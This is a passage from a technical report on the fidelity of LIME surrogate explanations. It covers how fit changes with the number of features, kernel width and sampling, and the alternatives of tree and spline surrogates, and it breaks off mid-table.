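As K grows, local R² usually rises quickly, then slowly, and then levels off. It can't fall as long as the search finds the best surrogate at each K. How fast R² rises depends on how the black box's local dependence is distributed across the features.

### What makes the curve steep or flat

The arithmetic is simplest when components are on or off independently of one another. Each feature then adds a fixed amount to R², whatever else the surrogate contains:

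$$\text{gain from feature } j = \frac{w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

If two features are on equally often, one with half the weight of the other adds a quarter as much to the fit, because the formula squares the weight. The best surrogate includes the features with the largest gains first, so each new feature adds no more than the one before it.

The table gives R² for three imaginary black boxes, each of which adds up the effects of 20 words. They differ only in how quickly the weights fall from the strongest word to the weakest.

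| K | Each weight half the previous one | Weights in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the fastest-falling weights, there is little reason to go beyond K = 2. With equal weights, the curve is a straight line and no value of K stands out. All three curves reach 1 because these black boxes have no interactions. If interactions made up 30% of the variance, the curves would level off at 0.70.

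When components are correlated, the gains in fit don't have to shrink as K grows. In the earlier example of three real words and a coincidental fourth, the third feature added far more than the second.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give some idea of how much fidelity is lost with a small K on real data. They trained a neural network on each of 16 tabular datasets and explained ten rows from each, allowing LIME five non-zero coefficients. To create the perturbed samples, they flipped each on/off feature with a probability of about 0.27. They also fitted a dense linear model, which could use all the features, to the same 5,000 samples. Their error measure is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the surrogate's output and the black box's.

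| Dataset | On/off features | Error of LIME with five coefficients | Error of the dense fit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0 |
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 17% |
| Adult | 42 | 0.144 | 0.114 | 21% |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.190 | 0.124 | 35% |
| Communities and Crime | 367 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 39% |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 67% |

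On the Adult census data, using every feature instead of five removes only about a fifth of the error. Most of the remaining error would probably remain with any linear surrogate, though some may come from restrictions on the dense fit, which had to match the black box exactly at the explained row and keep the total size of its weights to at most five. The reduction on the cancer dataset probably looks larger than it should, because an unrestricted regression with 1,652 weights and 5,000 samples would remove about a third of the error even if all the extra features were irrelevant.

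Koriche and colleagues also varied the cap from 1 to 8, but they plotted relevance error instead of fidelity. Relevance error measures how much the black box's output differs on inputs that the explanation does not distinguish from the original.

*ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for explaining the outputs of large language models, plots fit against the size of the surrogate. The surrogate is a sum of Fourier terms, each of which can involve one component or a combination of several. As usual, faithfulness rose with k, the number of largest terms kept, and then levelled off. About 200 terms often came close to the faithfulness of a much larger set, both for sentiment classification and for image captioning. But 200 terms are too many for a person to read easily, and k counts interactions as well as single features. The earlier *SPEX* (2025) measures faithfulness as R² over 10,000 random maskings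 of the input, with no extra weight for those near the original.

### More patches or more features

*REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) tested how LIME depends on the "number of features" in image classification. That term refers to the number of patches each image is cut into, which is d′ in this report's notation, not K. The surrogate is a ridge regression that gives every patch a weight.

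They fine-tuned an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, on four datasets: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs), FashionMNIST (clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten characters). It classified between 82% and 95% of the test images correctly. They divided each image into a grid of equal squares and hid squares by painting them grey. For each image they generated five explanations, using between 100 and 800 black-box evaluations per explanation. They scored the results in five ways:

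- **Local concordance** compares the surrogate with the black box on the original image. It is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|/C, where f(x) and g(x) are lists of class probabilities and C is the largest possible distance between two such lists.
- **Local fidelity** is the average of the same score over the perturbed images.
- **Prescriptivity** applies the score to a more distant image. The test hides the patches with the largest positive weights until the surrogate predicts a different class, then compares the two models there.
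- **Conciseness** is 1 if a single patch has all the importance and 0 if every patch is as important as the strongest.
- **Robustness** is the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same image.

For example, if the black box assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and the surrogate assigns 0.7 and 0.3, the absolute differences add up to 0.4 out of a maximum of 2, so local concordance is 0.8.

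As the number of patches grew, local concordance and local fidelity rose, while prescriptivity and robustness fell. Conciseness dipped at 64 patches but rose overall.

The rise in local fidelity resembles the curve for K but has a different cause. The number of patches LIME hides in this experiment depends on the kernel width σ and hardly at all on the total number of patches. Hiding four patches removes a quarter of an image divided into 16, but only a sixteenth of one divided into 64. The perturbed images are therefore closer to the original when the grid is finer. Sevillano-García and colleagues point this out and call the better local scores expected.

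Even a surrogate that ignored the image would tend to have higher local fidelity on a finer grid. If hiding a few small patches barely changes the black box's probabilities, a surrogate that always predicts their average has a local fidelity close to 1, but its local R² is zero because it reproduces none of the variation.

The fall in prescriptivity is consistent with the same explanation. Sevillano-García and colleagues attribute it to the number of patches the test has to hide to change the surrogate's predicted class, which is smaller when the image has fewer patches. With many small patches, the test has to hide more at once than were hidden in most of the samples used to fit the surrogate, so it evaluates the surrogate further from those samples.

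Conciseness also depends on the grid. Suppose four patches have full importance and the others have none. The score is 0.80 on a 16-patch grid and 0.95 on a 64-patch grid, although the reader looks at four patches in both cases.

Raising K leaves the perturbed samples and the black box's outputs unchanged, so the losses before and after are directly comparable. Changing the grid creates new samples with new outputs, and a finer grid won't necessarily fit better. Five selected patches cover 31% of an image divided into 16, but only 8% of one divided into 64. If a finer grid splits a patch containing a dog's face into four, the surrogate may need four features to represent what one covered before. A finer grid can locate the evidence more precisely, but the fit may also improve more slowly as K grows, which calls for a larger K. A report of an image explanation therefore needs to give both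 K and the number of patches in the grid.

### How omitted words change the weights of the others

In the earlier three-feature example, the weight of z₁ was 0.5 at every K. The weight stays constant whenever features are switched on or off independently, because the other features then appear just as often in samples with z₁ on as in samples with z₁ off. Leaving one of them out of the surrogate therefore doesn't change the weight of z₁.

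LIME's samples for text lack this property, because the copies differ in how many of the text's d distinct words they keep. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, if the kernel weights are ignored, p given words all survive with probability (d − p)/((p + 1)d). That is (d − 1)/(2d) for one word and (d − 2)/(3d) for two. The correlation between the presence of any two words follows from these probabilities:

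$$\rho = \frac{\dfrac{d-2}{3d} - \left(\dfrac{d-1}{2d}\right)^2}{\dfrac{d-1}{2d}\left(1 - \dfrac{d-1}{2d}\right)} = \frac{d-3}{3(d-1)}$$

The correlation is 0.26 for a text with ten distinct words and 0.33 for one with 100, and it approaches 1/3 as the text gets longer.

Now suppose that a long text contains two words that matter and that the black box computes

$$f = 0.4z_1 + 0.2z_2$$

Each word is present in about half of the copies. When word 1 is present, word 2 is present with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. When word 1 is missing, that probability is 1/3. A surrogate with K = 1 uses word 1, and its weight is the difference between two averages:

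- With word 1 present, the average output is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.533.
- With word 1 missing, the average output is 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.067.
- The weight is 0.533 − 0.067 ≈ 0.47.

With K = 2, the surrogate matches the black box exactly and the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. Leaving out word 2 therefore moves a third of its effect onto word 1. The regression does this because it improves the fit of the one-word surrogate, which has an R² of 0.86 but would have 0.84 if its weight were 0.4.

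Deleting word 1 from the text would lower the output by 0.40, not by the 0.47 a reader would expect from the one-word explanation. The weight of 0.47 is the average difference in output between copies with and without word 1, but those copies also differ in how often they contain word 2. The words do not interact, and word 1 does not matter less once word 2 is taken into account, though a reader who compares the two explanations might conclude either.

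LIME's default kernel reduces the effect by giving less weight to copies with many deletions. Putting the kernel into Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas gives a correlation of about 0.20 for long texts, so the weight of word 1 would be 0.44.

The distortion can be much larger when the surrogate omits many words. Suppose the black box adds up word effects, the surrogate keeps K words, and the true weights of the omitted words sum to B. Every pair of words has the same correlation, so a regression of one omitted word on the K retained words gives each of them the same coefficient b. Matching the covariances requires ρ = b(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Each retained weight therefore changes by

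$$\frac{\rho B}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

The next table applies this to a long text in which 20 words each add 0.03 to the output. The text columns use the default kernel's correlation of 0.20.

| K | R² if words were independent | R² with LIME's text samples | Weight shown for each word (true effect 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
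| 10 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With K = 5, the surrogate predicts that deleting all five words would lower the output by 0.40, but the output would fall by only 0.15. The surrogate still reaches an R² of 0.67 because the presence of the five words indicates how much of the rest of the text survived. So for text, an R² that rises quickly with K doesn't show that the black box depends on only a few words. The black box may depend equally on many words that LIME tends to delete together.

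Leakage can even reverse the sign of a weight. In a review with 50 distinct words, for example, nine words might each add 0.10 stars to a black box's predicted rating, one might subtract 0.03, and the other forty might each add 0.02. With the default K of 10, the package keeps the ten words with the largest effects and omits the other forty, whose effects sum to 0.80. This raises each displayed weight by about 0.05, so the negative word appears with a weight of about +0.02, and a reader would think it raises the rating. If half of the forty omitted words had negative effects of the same size, the omitted effects would sum to zero and the ten displayed weights would be correct.

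The problem largely disappears for tables and images. For tables, LIME redraws each column independently, and the kernel's weight is a product of one factor per column, so the on/off components remain uncorrelated after weighting. Garreau and von Luxburg show that columns the black box doesn't use get a weight of zero in the full surrogate, apart from sampling noise. Because the components are uncorrelated, this also holds at smaller K. For images, LIME switches patches on and off independently, and the kernel adds only a tiny correlation when there are many patches. Changing K can still shift the weights slightly, because random samples contain chance correlations.

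Mardaoui and Garreau's reassuring results for text apply to a surrogate that contains every word, since their analysis leaves out feature selection. They prove that if a black box only tests whether one word is present, that word gets a weight of one and all the others get zero. They also prove that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, which helps with random forests because a forest averages many trees. This second property fails with K = 1. Explaining 0.4z₁ alone gives a weight of 0.4 on word 1, and explaining 0.2z₂ alone gives a weight of 0.2 on word 2, but explaining their sum gives a single weight of 0.47 on word 1 (ignoring the kernel).

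Users can check for leakage by fitting a surrogate with all the words to the same samples and comparing the weights, which requires no more black-box queries. But the full surrogate has errors of its own. Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values, which measure how often a word occurs in a text relative to how common it is elsewhere, and scale each text's vector of values to length one. Deleting some words therefore increases the values of those that remain. For a linear model on such values, with a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau find that each word's weight is about 1.36 times its actual contribution to the prediction. Users can measure a word's effect directly by deleting it from the original text and rerunning the black box, which takes one query per word.

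## When does a linear surrogate stay unfaithful at every K?

On a given set of samples, the linear surrogate that uses every component fits at least as well as any that uses fewer. If its local R² is 0.3, raising K makes the explanation longer but can't raise R² above 0.3. The poor fit can come from the on/off components, interactions between them, or the kernel width.

### What on/off components cannot express

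Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, but LIME can only hide patches. By default, the software fills each hidden patch with that patch's mean colour, so every altered copy is still sepia. The black box will probably give all the copies much the same output, so the surrogate's weights will be close to zero.

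Filling a hidden patch with grey removes some of the sepia, so the predicted probability might fall in proportion to the hidden area. If the image has 20 equal patches, each would then account for a twentieth of the total effect, and a surrogate with K = 20 would have an R² of 1. The reader would see 20 equally important patches and no mention of colour. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee that the components can represent the reason for a prediction. Adding a component that switches the tint on and off would solve the problem, but a user would have to suspect the tint first.

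Tabular LIME has a similar limit because it groups feature values into ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg show that it gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two rows whose values fall in the same ranges. The surrogate has one output for all those rows, even if the black box's outputs for them differ.

Suppose a black box has a single input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs that value unchanged. The explained value is 0.6, which falls in the range from 0.5 to 0.75. The average output is 0.625 inside this range and 0.458 outside it, and the surrogate can only output those two numbers. If all samples count equally, its R² is 0.06. For a value in the top quarter it would be 0.56, because the two averages are further apart. Raising K cannot improve the fit, even though the black box is linear, because the surrogate already uses the only feature.

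Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more ranges, or none, when the exact value matters. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper recommends against dividing numerical columns into ranges. In this example, a surrogate that used the raw value would be exact.

### The exclusive-or example

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that, even with suitable components, there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear close to the explained input. The interaction in the earlier three-feature example left only about 3% of the variance unexplained, but an exclusive-or can leave all of it unexplained.

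Let f be 1 when exactly one of z₁ and z₂ is on, and 0 otherwise. The explained input is x = (1, 1), where f(x) = 0. Suppose each component stays on in a perturbed sample with probability q, independently of the other. When z₁ is on, the output is 1 only if z₂ is off, so the average output is 1 − q. When z₁ is off, the average is q. The weight of z₁ is the difference, 1 − 2q, and the weight of z₂ is the same. The fit of the two-feature surrogate is

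$$R^2 = \frac{(1-2q)^2}{1-2q(1-q)}$$

At q = 0.5 both weights are zero. The best linear surrogate is the constant 0.5, its R² is 0, and it is wrong by 0.5 on every copy, including the explained input. At q = 0.9 the best surrogate is g = 1.62 − 0.8z₁ − 0.8z₂:

| Copy (z₁, z₂) | Probability at q = 0.9 | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | 0.09 | 1 | 0.82 |
| (0, 1) | 0.09 | 1 | 0.82 |
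| (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 1.62 |

R² is now about 0.78 with the same two features and 0.39 with K = 1. The surrogate correctly shows that switching off either component raises the output. It is badly wrong about switching off both, but copies with both off are so rare that the error barely lowers R². The higher R² applies to a smaller neighbourhood, and the surrogate describes the whole exclusive-or no better than before.

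How faithful a surrogate with a given K can be therefore depends on how local the samples are. Koriche and colleagues draw samples of this kind, in which each changed component makes a copy less likely by a constant factor. In their experiments described earlier, they flipped each feature with a probability of about 0.27, which would give an R² of 0.35 here. LIME's image sampler uses q = 0.5, and with many patches the default kernel barely changes the effective probability, so an exclusive-or between two patches would hardly show up in the explanation at any K.

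When more components interact, samples must stay even closer to the instance being explained for a linear surrogate to be faithful. If f is 1 when an odd number of components is on, then at q = 0.9 the full linear surrogate has an R² of 0.45 for four components and 0.07 for ten. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) proposes adding interaction terms to the surrogate. Using trees or splines can also make it more flexible.

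### The weights LIME returns with many samples

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the weights that a version of tabular LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. They make four assumptions:

- The black box is linear, with slope a_j for column j.
- The samples follow a normal distribution with mean μ_j in column j and the same standard deviation s in every column.
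- The kernel uses the distance between the actual rows, whereas the package compares their on/off lists.
- The complexity term Ω is zero.

With high probability, the weights lie within an error proportional to 1/√n of the following values, where n is the number of samples:

$$w_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

Here α_j is the kernel-weighted share of samples whose value in column j falls in the same range as the explained value. The quantity −θ_j/α_j is the kernel-weighted average value inside that range minus the kernel-weighted average over all samples. Dividing it by 1 − α_j gives the average inside the range minus the average outside it, so the weight is the slope a_j times that difference.

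This difference can be zero even when the slope is large. The kernel pulls the weighted centre of the samples from the training mean μ_j towards the explained value x_j. At one particular width, the centre may coincide with the midpoint m_j of the range. The averages inside and outside the range are then equal, and the column gets a weight of zero. This happens when

$$\sigma^2 = s^2\,\frac{x_j - m_j}{m_j - \mu_j}$$

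A positive solution for the kernel width σ exists only if the midpoint lies between the training mean and the explained value.

For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a slope of 10 and an explained value of 0.5, the formula gives a weight of about +1.3 at kernel width 1, zero at width 0.69 and −1.1 at width 0.5. The explained value lies in the third quarter of the data, which runs from 0 to 0.67, and is closer to the top of that range than to the bottom. With a narrow kernel, the outside samples that count most are therefore mainly those above the range. Values inside the range are lower than these, so the weight becomes negative.

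Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect in a simulation with ten columns and the black box f = 10x₁ − 10x₂. At width 1, the first two columns had weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although f is equally steep in both. At width 0.53, the second column's weight vanished but the first column's did not. They also found that the surrogate's output at the explained row usually differs from the black box's, even though f is linear.

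Setting Ω to zero removes the cap, so these results describe a surrogate with every column, the largest K possible. A column with a weight of zero in that surrogate would also have a weight of zero at any smaller K, because the on/off features are uncorrelated under these assumptions. Garreau and von Luxburg expect a non-zero Ω to make zero weights more likely. But their formula leaves out feature selection, so it doesn't give the fit at K = 5 or the chance that LIME selects a particular column.

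### The same question for the default package

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the same two researchers analysed the package's own kernel and sampling method. They allow any bounded black box, but still set Ω to zero and leave out feature selection. All columns are numerical, and the explained row must lie within the ranges the package uses. With many samples, the weights approach

$$w_j = \frac{pc}{c^{d}(pc-1)}\Bigl(pc\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_j f(z)] - \mathbb{E}[\pi f(z)]\Bigr), \qquad c = \frac{1}{p} + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{p}\Bigr)e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

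where p is the number of ranges per column, d the number of columns, π a sample's proximity weight, and 𝔼 the average over random samples. The formula reduces to something simple: w_j is the kernel-weighted average output when column j is in the explained row's range, minus the average when it is not. The result is a weak guide at widths below 1, where the number of samples it requires becomes impractical once there are more than about ten columns.

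For a linear black box, the width cancels out of the formula. The disappearance at width 0.53 therefore came from the earlier paper's simplified setting. In the default package, changing the width cannot make a weight vanish, but changing the number of ranges can. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the explained value is just above zero. With four ranges, the average in the explained range is 2.5 and the average outside it is about −0.8, so the weight is 3.3 times the slope. With five ranges, the value falls in the middle one, so both averages are zero and the weight vanishes. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison with ten columns, going from four ranges to five brought every weight close to zero.

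For a non-linear black box the width matters again. The exclusive-or shows this if z₁ and z₂ stand for two columns being in the explained row's ranges. With four ranges per column, the formula gives both columns a weight of

$$w = 1 - \frac{2}{1+3e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

| Kernel width σ | Weight of each column | R² with both columns |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | +0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1.06 (default for two columns) | +0.32 | 0.18 |
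| 0.675 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.98 | 0.98 |

At the default width, the explanation has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of changing one value. Moving either column out of its range raises the output from 0 to 1, but the positive weights imply that it would fall. The positive sign is correct as an average over the samples, most of which have at least one column out of range. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar change of sign on wine data with a kernel regressor (a smooth non-linear model) as the black box.

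### When the kernel is too narrow

Judging by the exclusive-or table, the kernel should be as narrow as possible. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses Taylor's theorem to make the same case for smooth black boxes, because a straight line approximates a smooth function better over a shorter distance. In practice, LIME stops working before the kernel gets that narrow.

Gaudel and colleagues used tabular LIME, without dividing feature values into ranges, to explain a random forest trained on the UCI wine dataset. They set K to 4 and tried kernel widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100. At 0.1, every weight was zero. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two rows whose R² they plotted across widths, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variance, and R² didn't always rise as the kernel widened.

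They trace the zero weights to the order of LIME's steps. LIME draws its samples the same way at every kernel width and applies the kernel afterwards. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the sample weight falls on the explained input, so the regression effectively has one data point and can only return a constant.

The package's ridge penalty adds to the problem, and it matters most when nearly all the proximity weights are close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all the surrogate's coefficients go to zero as the kernel width does, and their experiments, which include the penalty, agree. But their formula omits the penalty, and in the exclusive-or example it gives coefficients that approach −1 instead. With the package's penalty and 5,000 samples, these coefficients would be about −0.77 at width 0.3, −0.24 at 0.25 and almost zero at 0.2.

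Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, a modified LIME that draws all samples at a distance comparable to the width σ and weights them equally. To allow small steps, it replaces the on/off switches with values between 0 and 1. For example, an image patch with a value of 0.9 is a blend of 90% original and 10% black. For tables, s-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the row. If there is no cap on K and the black box is smooth, the surrogate's weights approach the black box's gradient (its rate of change along each feature) as σ goes to zero.

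They compared the two methods at the same K, each at the width that gave it the highest average R². The table shows some of the results:

| Data | Black box | K | R² of LIME | R² of s-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar10 (photographs) | AlexNet | 10 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | VGG16 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| FordA (time series) | ResNet | 6 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Compas (criminal records) | Neural network | 6 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
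| Compas | Logistic regression | 11 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Compas | Random forest | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

K is the same in each row, so the gains in R² come from how the methods sample and weight the neighbourhood. These gains probably overstate the improvement, because R² depends on the neighbourhood and the s-LIME samples can lie much closer to the input. A separate test avoids this problem by using an interpretable model as the black box and measuring what share of the features it uses appear in the explanation. For logistic regression on Compas, the s-LIME explanations included all of these features on average, and the LIME explanations included 52%.

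Random forests and decision trees have flat outputs with sudden jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local s-LIME explanation is uninformative. The method also can't handle text, because a word can't be partly present. The best width can vary greatly between inputs to the same black box. For three inputs to a ResNet, it ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02.

### When the kernel is too wide

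A wide kernel gives the regression plenty of data, but much of it comes from places where the black box behaves differently than it does near the explained point. Kopper shows this with a random forest trained on a wave-shaped relationship. The curve has a slope of about −4.5 near one point, and LIME recovers it with a kernel width of 0.08. At a width of 2, the average slope is +0.64, which reflects the overall trend of the data but has the wrong sign at the explained point.

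Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found the same bias at the package's default width. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and explained three of its predictions. The boundary between the classes runs in a different direction near each of the three points, but LIME's lines had similar slopes. They then drew new points uniformly from a ball around the explained input and scored how well the surrogate reproduced the black box's classes there. The score was lower in small balls than in large ones, whereas a local explanation should be more accurate close to the input.

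Narrowing the kernel raised the average score on the half-moons from 0.89 to 0.96, but on four real datasets, a narrower width chosen for performance changed the score by no more than 0.03 in either direction. Laugel and colleagues then tried sampling around the nearest point that the black box puts in the other class. This raised the scores on the real datasets by 0.10 to 0.18 over default LIME. For classifiers, at least, the location of the samples seems to matter more than how LIME weights them afterwards.

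Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels for tabular data and consider the default width satisfactory, because the surrogate's weights can vanish or change sign at small widths. A wide kernel makes the weights less sensitive to its exact width, but it doesn't make them local. In the exclusive-or example, the weights approach +0.50 as the kernel widens, which is still the wrong sign for the effect of changing a single feature.

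A range of kernel widths between the two extremes may work. Kopper simulated a black box whose output rises with a slope of 5 until the feature reaches 5 and is flat afterwards. LIME recovered the local slope at widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Narrower kernels gave erratic slopes, and wider ones averaged the two parts. The workable range shrank when the function had more bends.

Some predictions may have no kernel width that gives an explanation both local and repeatable. Kopper explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with K = 3, and repeated the fit at kernel widths from almost 0 to 20. For a few of the days, a narrow range of widths met both conditions. For many others, the selected features varied from run to run until the kernel was so wide that the surrogate described the data as a whole.

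## Does a richer surrogate escape the trade-off?

LIME's objective allows any interpretable model as the surrogate, and several researchers have replaced the linear one with a tree or a spline. These surrogates can represent interactions and nonlinear effects that a linear surrogate can't, so they often match the black box more closely. They also give the reader more to take in, and most published comparisons don't control for this added complexity. In some comparisons, much of the gain comes from better sampling, which a linear surrogate could use too.

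A richer surrogate still needs a limit on its size:

| Surrogate | What limits its size | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | K, the number of non-zero weights | One weight per feature |
| Decision tree | Depth or number of leaves | A chain of yes/no splits and an output for each leaf |
| Spline (MARS) | Number of terms, and number of features per term | Slopes, and the values at which they change |
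| Neural decision tree | Size of the starting tree, and sharpness of its splits | The same tree with gradual splits |

MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) builds its surrogate from hinge terms such as max(0, x − t), which is zero until x reaches t and then rises in a straight line. Kopper's simulated slope, which turns flat at x = 5, needs only one hinge. The surrogate g = c − 5 · max(0, 5 − x), where c is the level of the flat part, fits it at any kernel width.

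In bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself"), Sokol and colleagues divide surrogate explainers into three modules that developers can replace separately: the interpretable representation, the sampling, and the model that generates the explanation. To show that an improvement comes from the surrogate model, an experiment has to change only that last module.

### What a small tree adds

In the earlier three-feature example, z₁ and z₂ interact. A tree that splits on z₁ and then on z₂ has four leaves, and each leaf outputs the black box's average over the inputs that reach it:

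| | z₂ off | z₂ on |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ off | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| z₁ on | 0.55 | 0.95 |

In the tree, switching z₂ on adds 0.20 when z₁ is off and 0.40 when z₁ is on, exactly as in the black box. The linear surrogate gives z₂ a weight of 0.3 in both cases. But the tree has no single number for z₂, so the reader has to compare leaves to see its effect.

The tree's R² is 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the linear surrogate with K = 2. But the tree contains four numbers, and that linear surrogate contains three, including its constant. The linear surrogate with K = 3 also contains four numbers and has the same R² as the tree. A tree of depth three, with eight leaves, would fit perfectly. The tree's advantage is much larger for the exclusive-or, since a tree of depth two fits it exactly and a linear surrogate may have an R² of zero.

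Finding that tree can be hard. Ordinary tree learners choose one split at a time, and when the two components of an exclusive-or are each on half the time, splitting on either one alone doesn't reduce the error. If the input has 18 other components that the black box ignores, error reduction gives the learner no basis for choosing one of the two relevant components first.

Trees also represent simple sums awkwardly. Ten linear weights exactly reproduce a black box that adds up ten equally weighted words, but a tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations. A tree of depth nine has 512 leaves and an R² of 0.90, the same R² as a linear surrogate with nine words.

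For tables, another advantage of a tree is that it chooses its own value ranges. Sokol and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction on the same kind of half-moon data that Laugel and colleagues used. The linear surrogate gave weights of −1.10 and 0.69 and put part of one moon in the wrong class. The tree followed the boundary much better. One short rule they read from it, which describes only some of its leaves, was that a point is blue if its horizontal value is at most 0.265 or its vertical value is above 0.609.

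### One tree for several classes

LIME explains each class separately, and these explanations can be hard to reconcile. LIMEtree, by Sokol and Flach, instead fits one regression tree whose leaves each contain a probability for every class of interest.

In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Sokol and Flach explain a black box's predictions for a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, cut into eight segments. The black box gives "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. A surrogate tree of depth two splits first on the segment with the ball. If that segment is hidden, the tree then splits on the dog's face. Labrador is slightly ahead when the face is hidden, and golden retriever when it is visible. The tree has 12 probabilities, fewer than the 24 weights in three full linear explanations, and the reader can compare the classes directly.

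It is also misleading about the effect of hiding only the ball. When Sokol and Flach did this, the black box gave golden retriever a probability of 97%, far from a close call. The leaf for "ball hidden, face visible" averages over 64 altered copies, most of which have several other segments hidden too.

A modified version of LIMEtree addresses this by replacing each leaf's average with the black box's output for the least-altered input in that leaf. In the three-feature example, the four leaves would become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The tree would then match the black box exactly at the explained input, but its R² over all eight inputs would fall from 0.97 to 0.94.

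Sokol and Flach compared the methods on three image datasets and two tabular ones. They turned off LIME's feature selection, so the linear surrogate was as faithful as it could be. The basic tree was more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. The modified tree needed three quarters of its complexity to beat LIME on images, and on tabular data it was less faithful than the basic tree even at full depth. Because the two methods differed only in the surrogate, the gain came from using a tree. For images, Sokol and Flach fitted both surrogates to every possible on/off combination, so random sampling can't explain the gain either.

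The comparison of complexity is much less convincing, because the tree can count as simpler while containing far more to read. For LIME, complexity is the share of components with non-zero weights, and for the tree it is depth as a share of the maximum. With eight segments, two thirds of the maximum depth is a little over five levels. A tree with five levels can have 32 leaves, which makes 96 probabilities for three classes, while three full linear surrogates have 27 numbers including their constants. On the forest dataset, which has 54 columns, two thirds means 36 levels and potentially thousands of leaves.

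### The case for dropping the size limit

Sokol and Flach reply that users don't need to read the tree. Software can search it and return something short, such as the smallest change that would alter the prediction. In the photograph, for example, LIMEtree finds that hiding three particular segments while keeping the ball changes the prediction to golden retriever, with a probability of 54%. That answer is just as easy to understand when the tree has 200 leaves, and a larger tree gives the search more possibilities.

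They therefore argue that the complexity penalty can be dropped for images and text unless the user wants to see the tree's structure. For tables, they also make an exception for rules, because these can become long. A tree with one leaf for each of the 2^d on/off combinations of d components is perfectly faithful over those combinations, provided the black box always gives the same output for the same input. This guarantee doesn't extend to tables, because many different rows share the same on/off combination.

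This is a good argument for judging the answer a person sees instead of the model behind it. But a complete tree is a lookup table of the black box's outputs, so it simplifies nothing. Building one takes 256 queries for eight segments and more than a million for 20. Software could search the stored outputs directly, without fitting a tree. A short answer also covers only one question, whereas a short list of weights is meant to summarise the whole neighbourhood.

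Sokol and Flach piloted their method with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Participants saw images containing three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and answered questions such as how the cat's presence affects the model's confidence in the dog. Everyone used both six LIME explanations and one tree covering the same six predictions, in random order, after a short tutorial on reading the tree.

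The eight participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. They all rated LIME easy or very easy to work with and the tree difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach suspect that the participants misread LIME's explanations and were too confident about them. The result is encouraging for small trees, but eight people are too few to settle the matter. A tree over three segments has at most eight leaves, so the pilot provides no evidence about large trees. It also didn't test the automatic answers that the case for dropping the limit depends on.

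### Splines and the contribution of sampling

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which combines a MARS surrogate with the sampler from LEMON, a 2023 method that changes how LIME draws samples but keeps its linear surrogate. The sampler picks a random direction from the explained row and then a distance, and the kernel determines how likely each distance is. Comparing LIME with LEMON therefore shows roughly what the sampling contributes, and comparing LEMON with HF-LIME shows what the MARS surrogate adds.

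The experiments covered five tabular datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, and measured error as the root mean squared difference between surrogate and black box on 50,000 new samples. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, while HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON keeps the linear surrogate that HF-LIME replaces with a spline, so most of the improvement over LIME appears without the spline.

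The spline's contribution depends on the black box. Averaging the published errors over the five datasets at LIME's default kernel width gives:

| Black box | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
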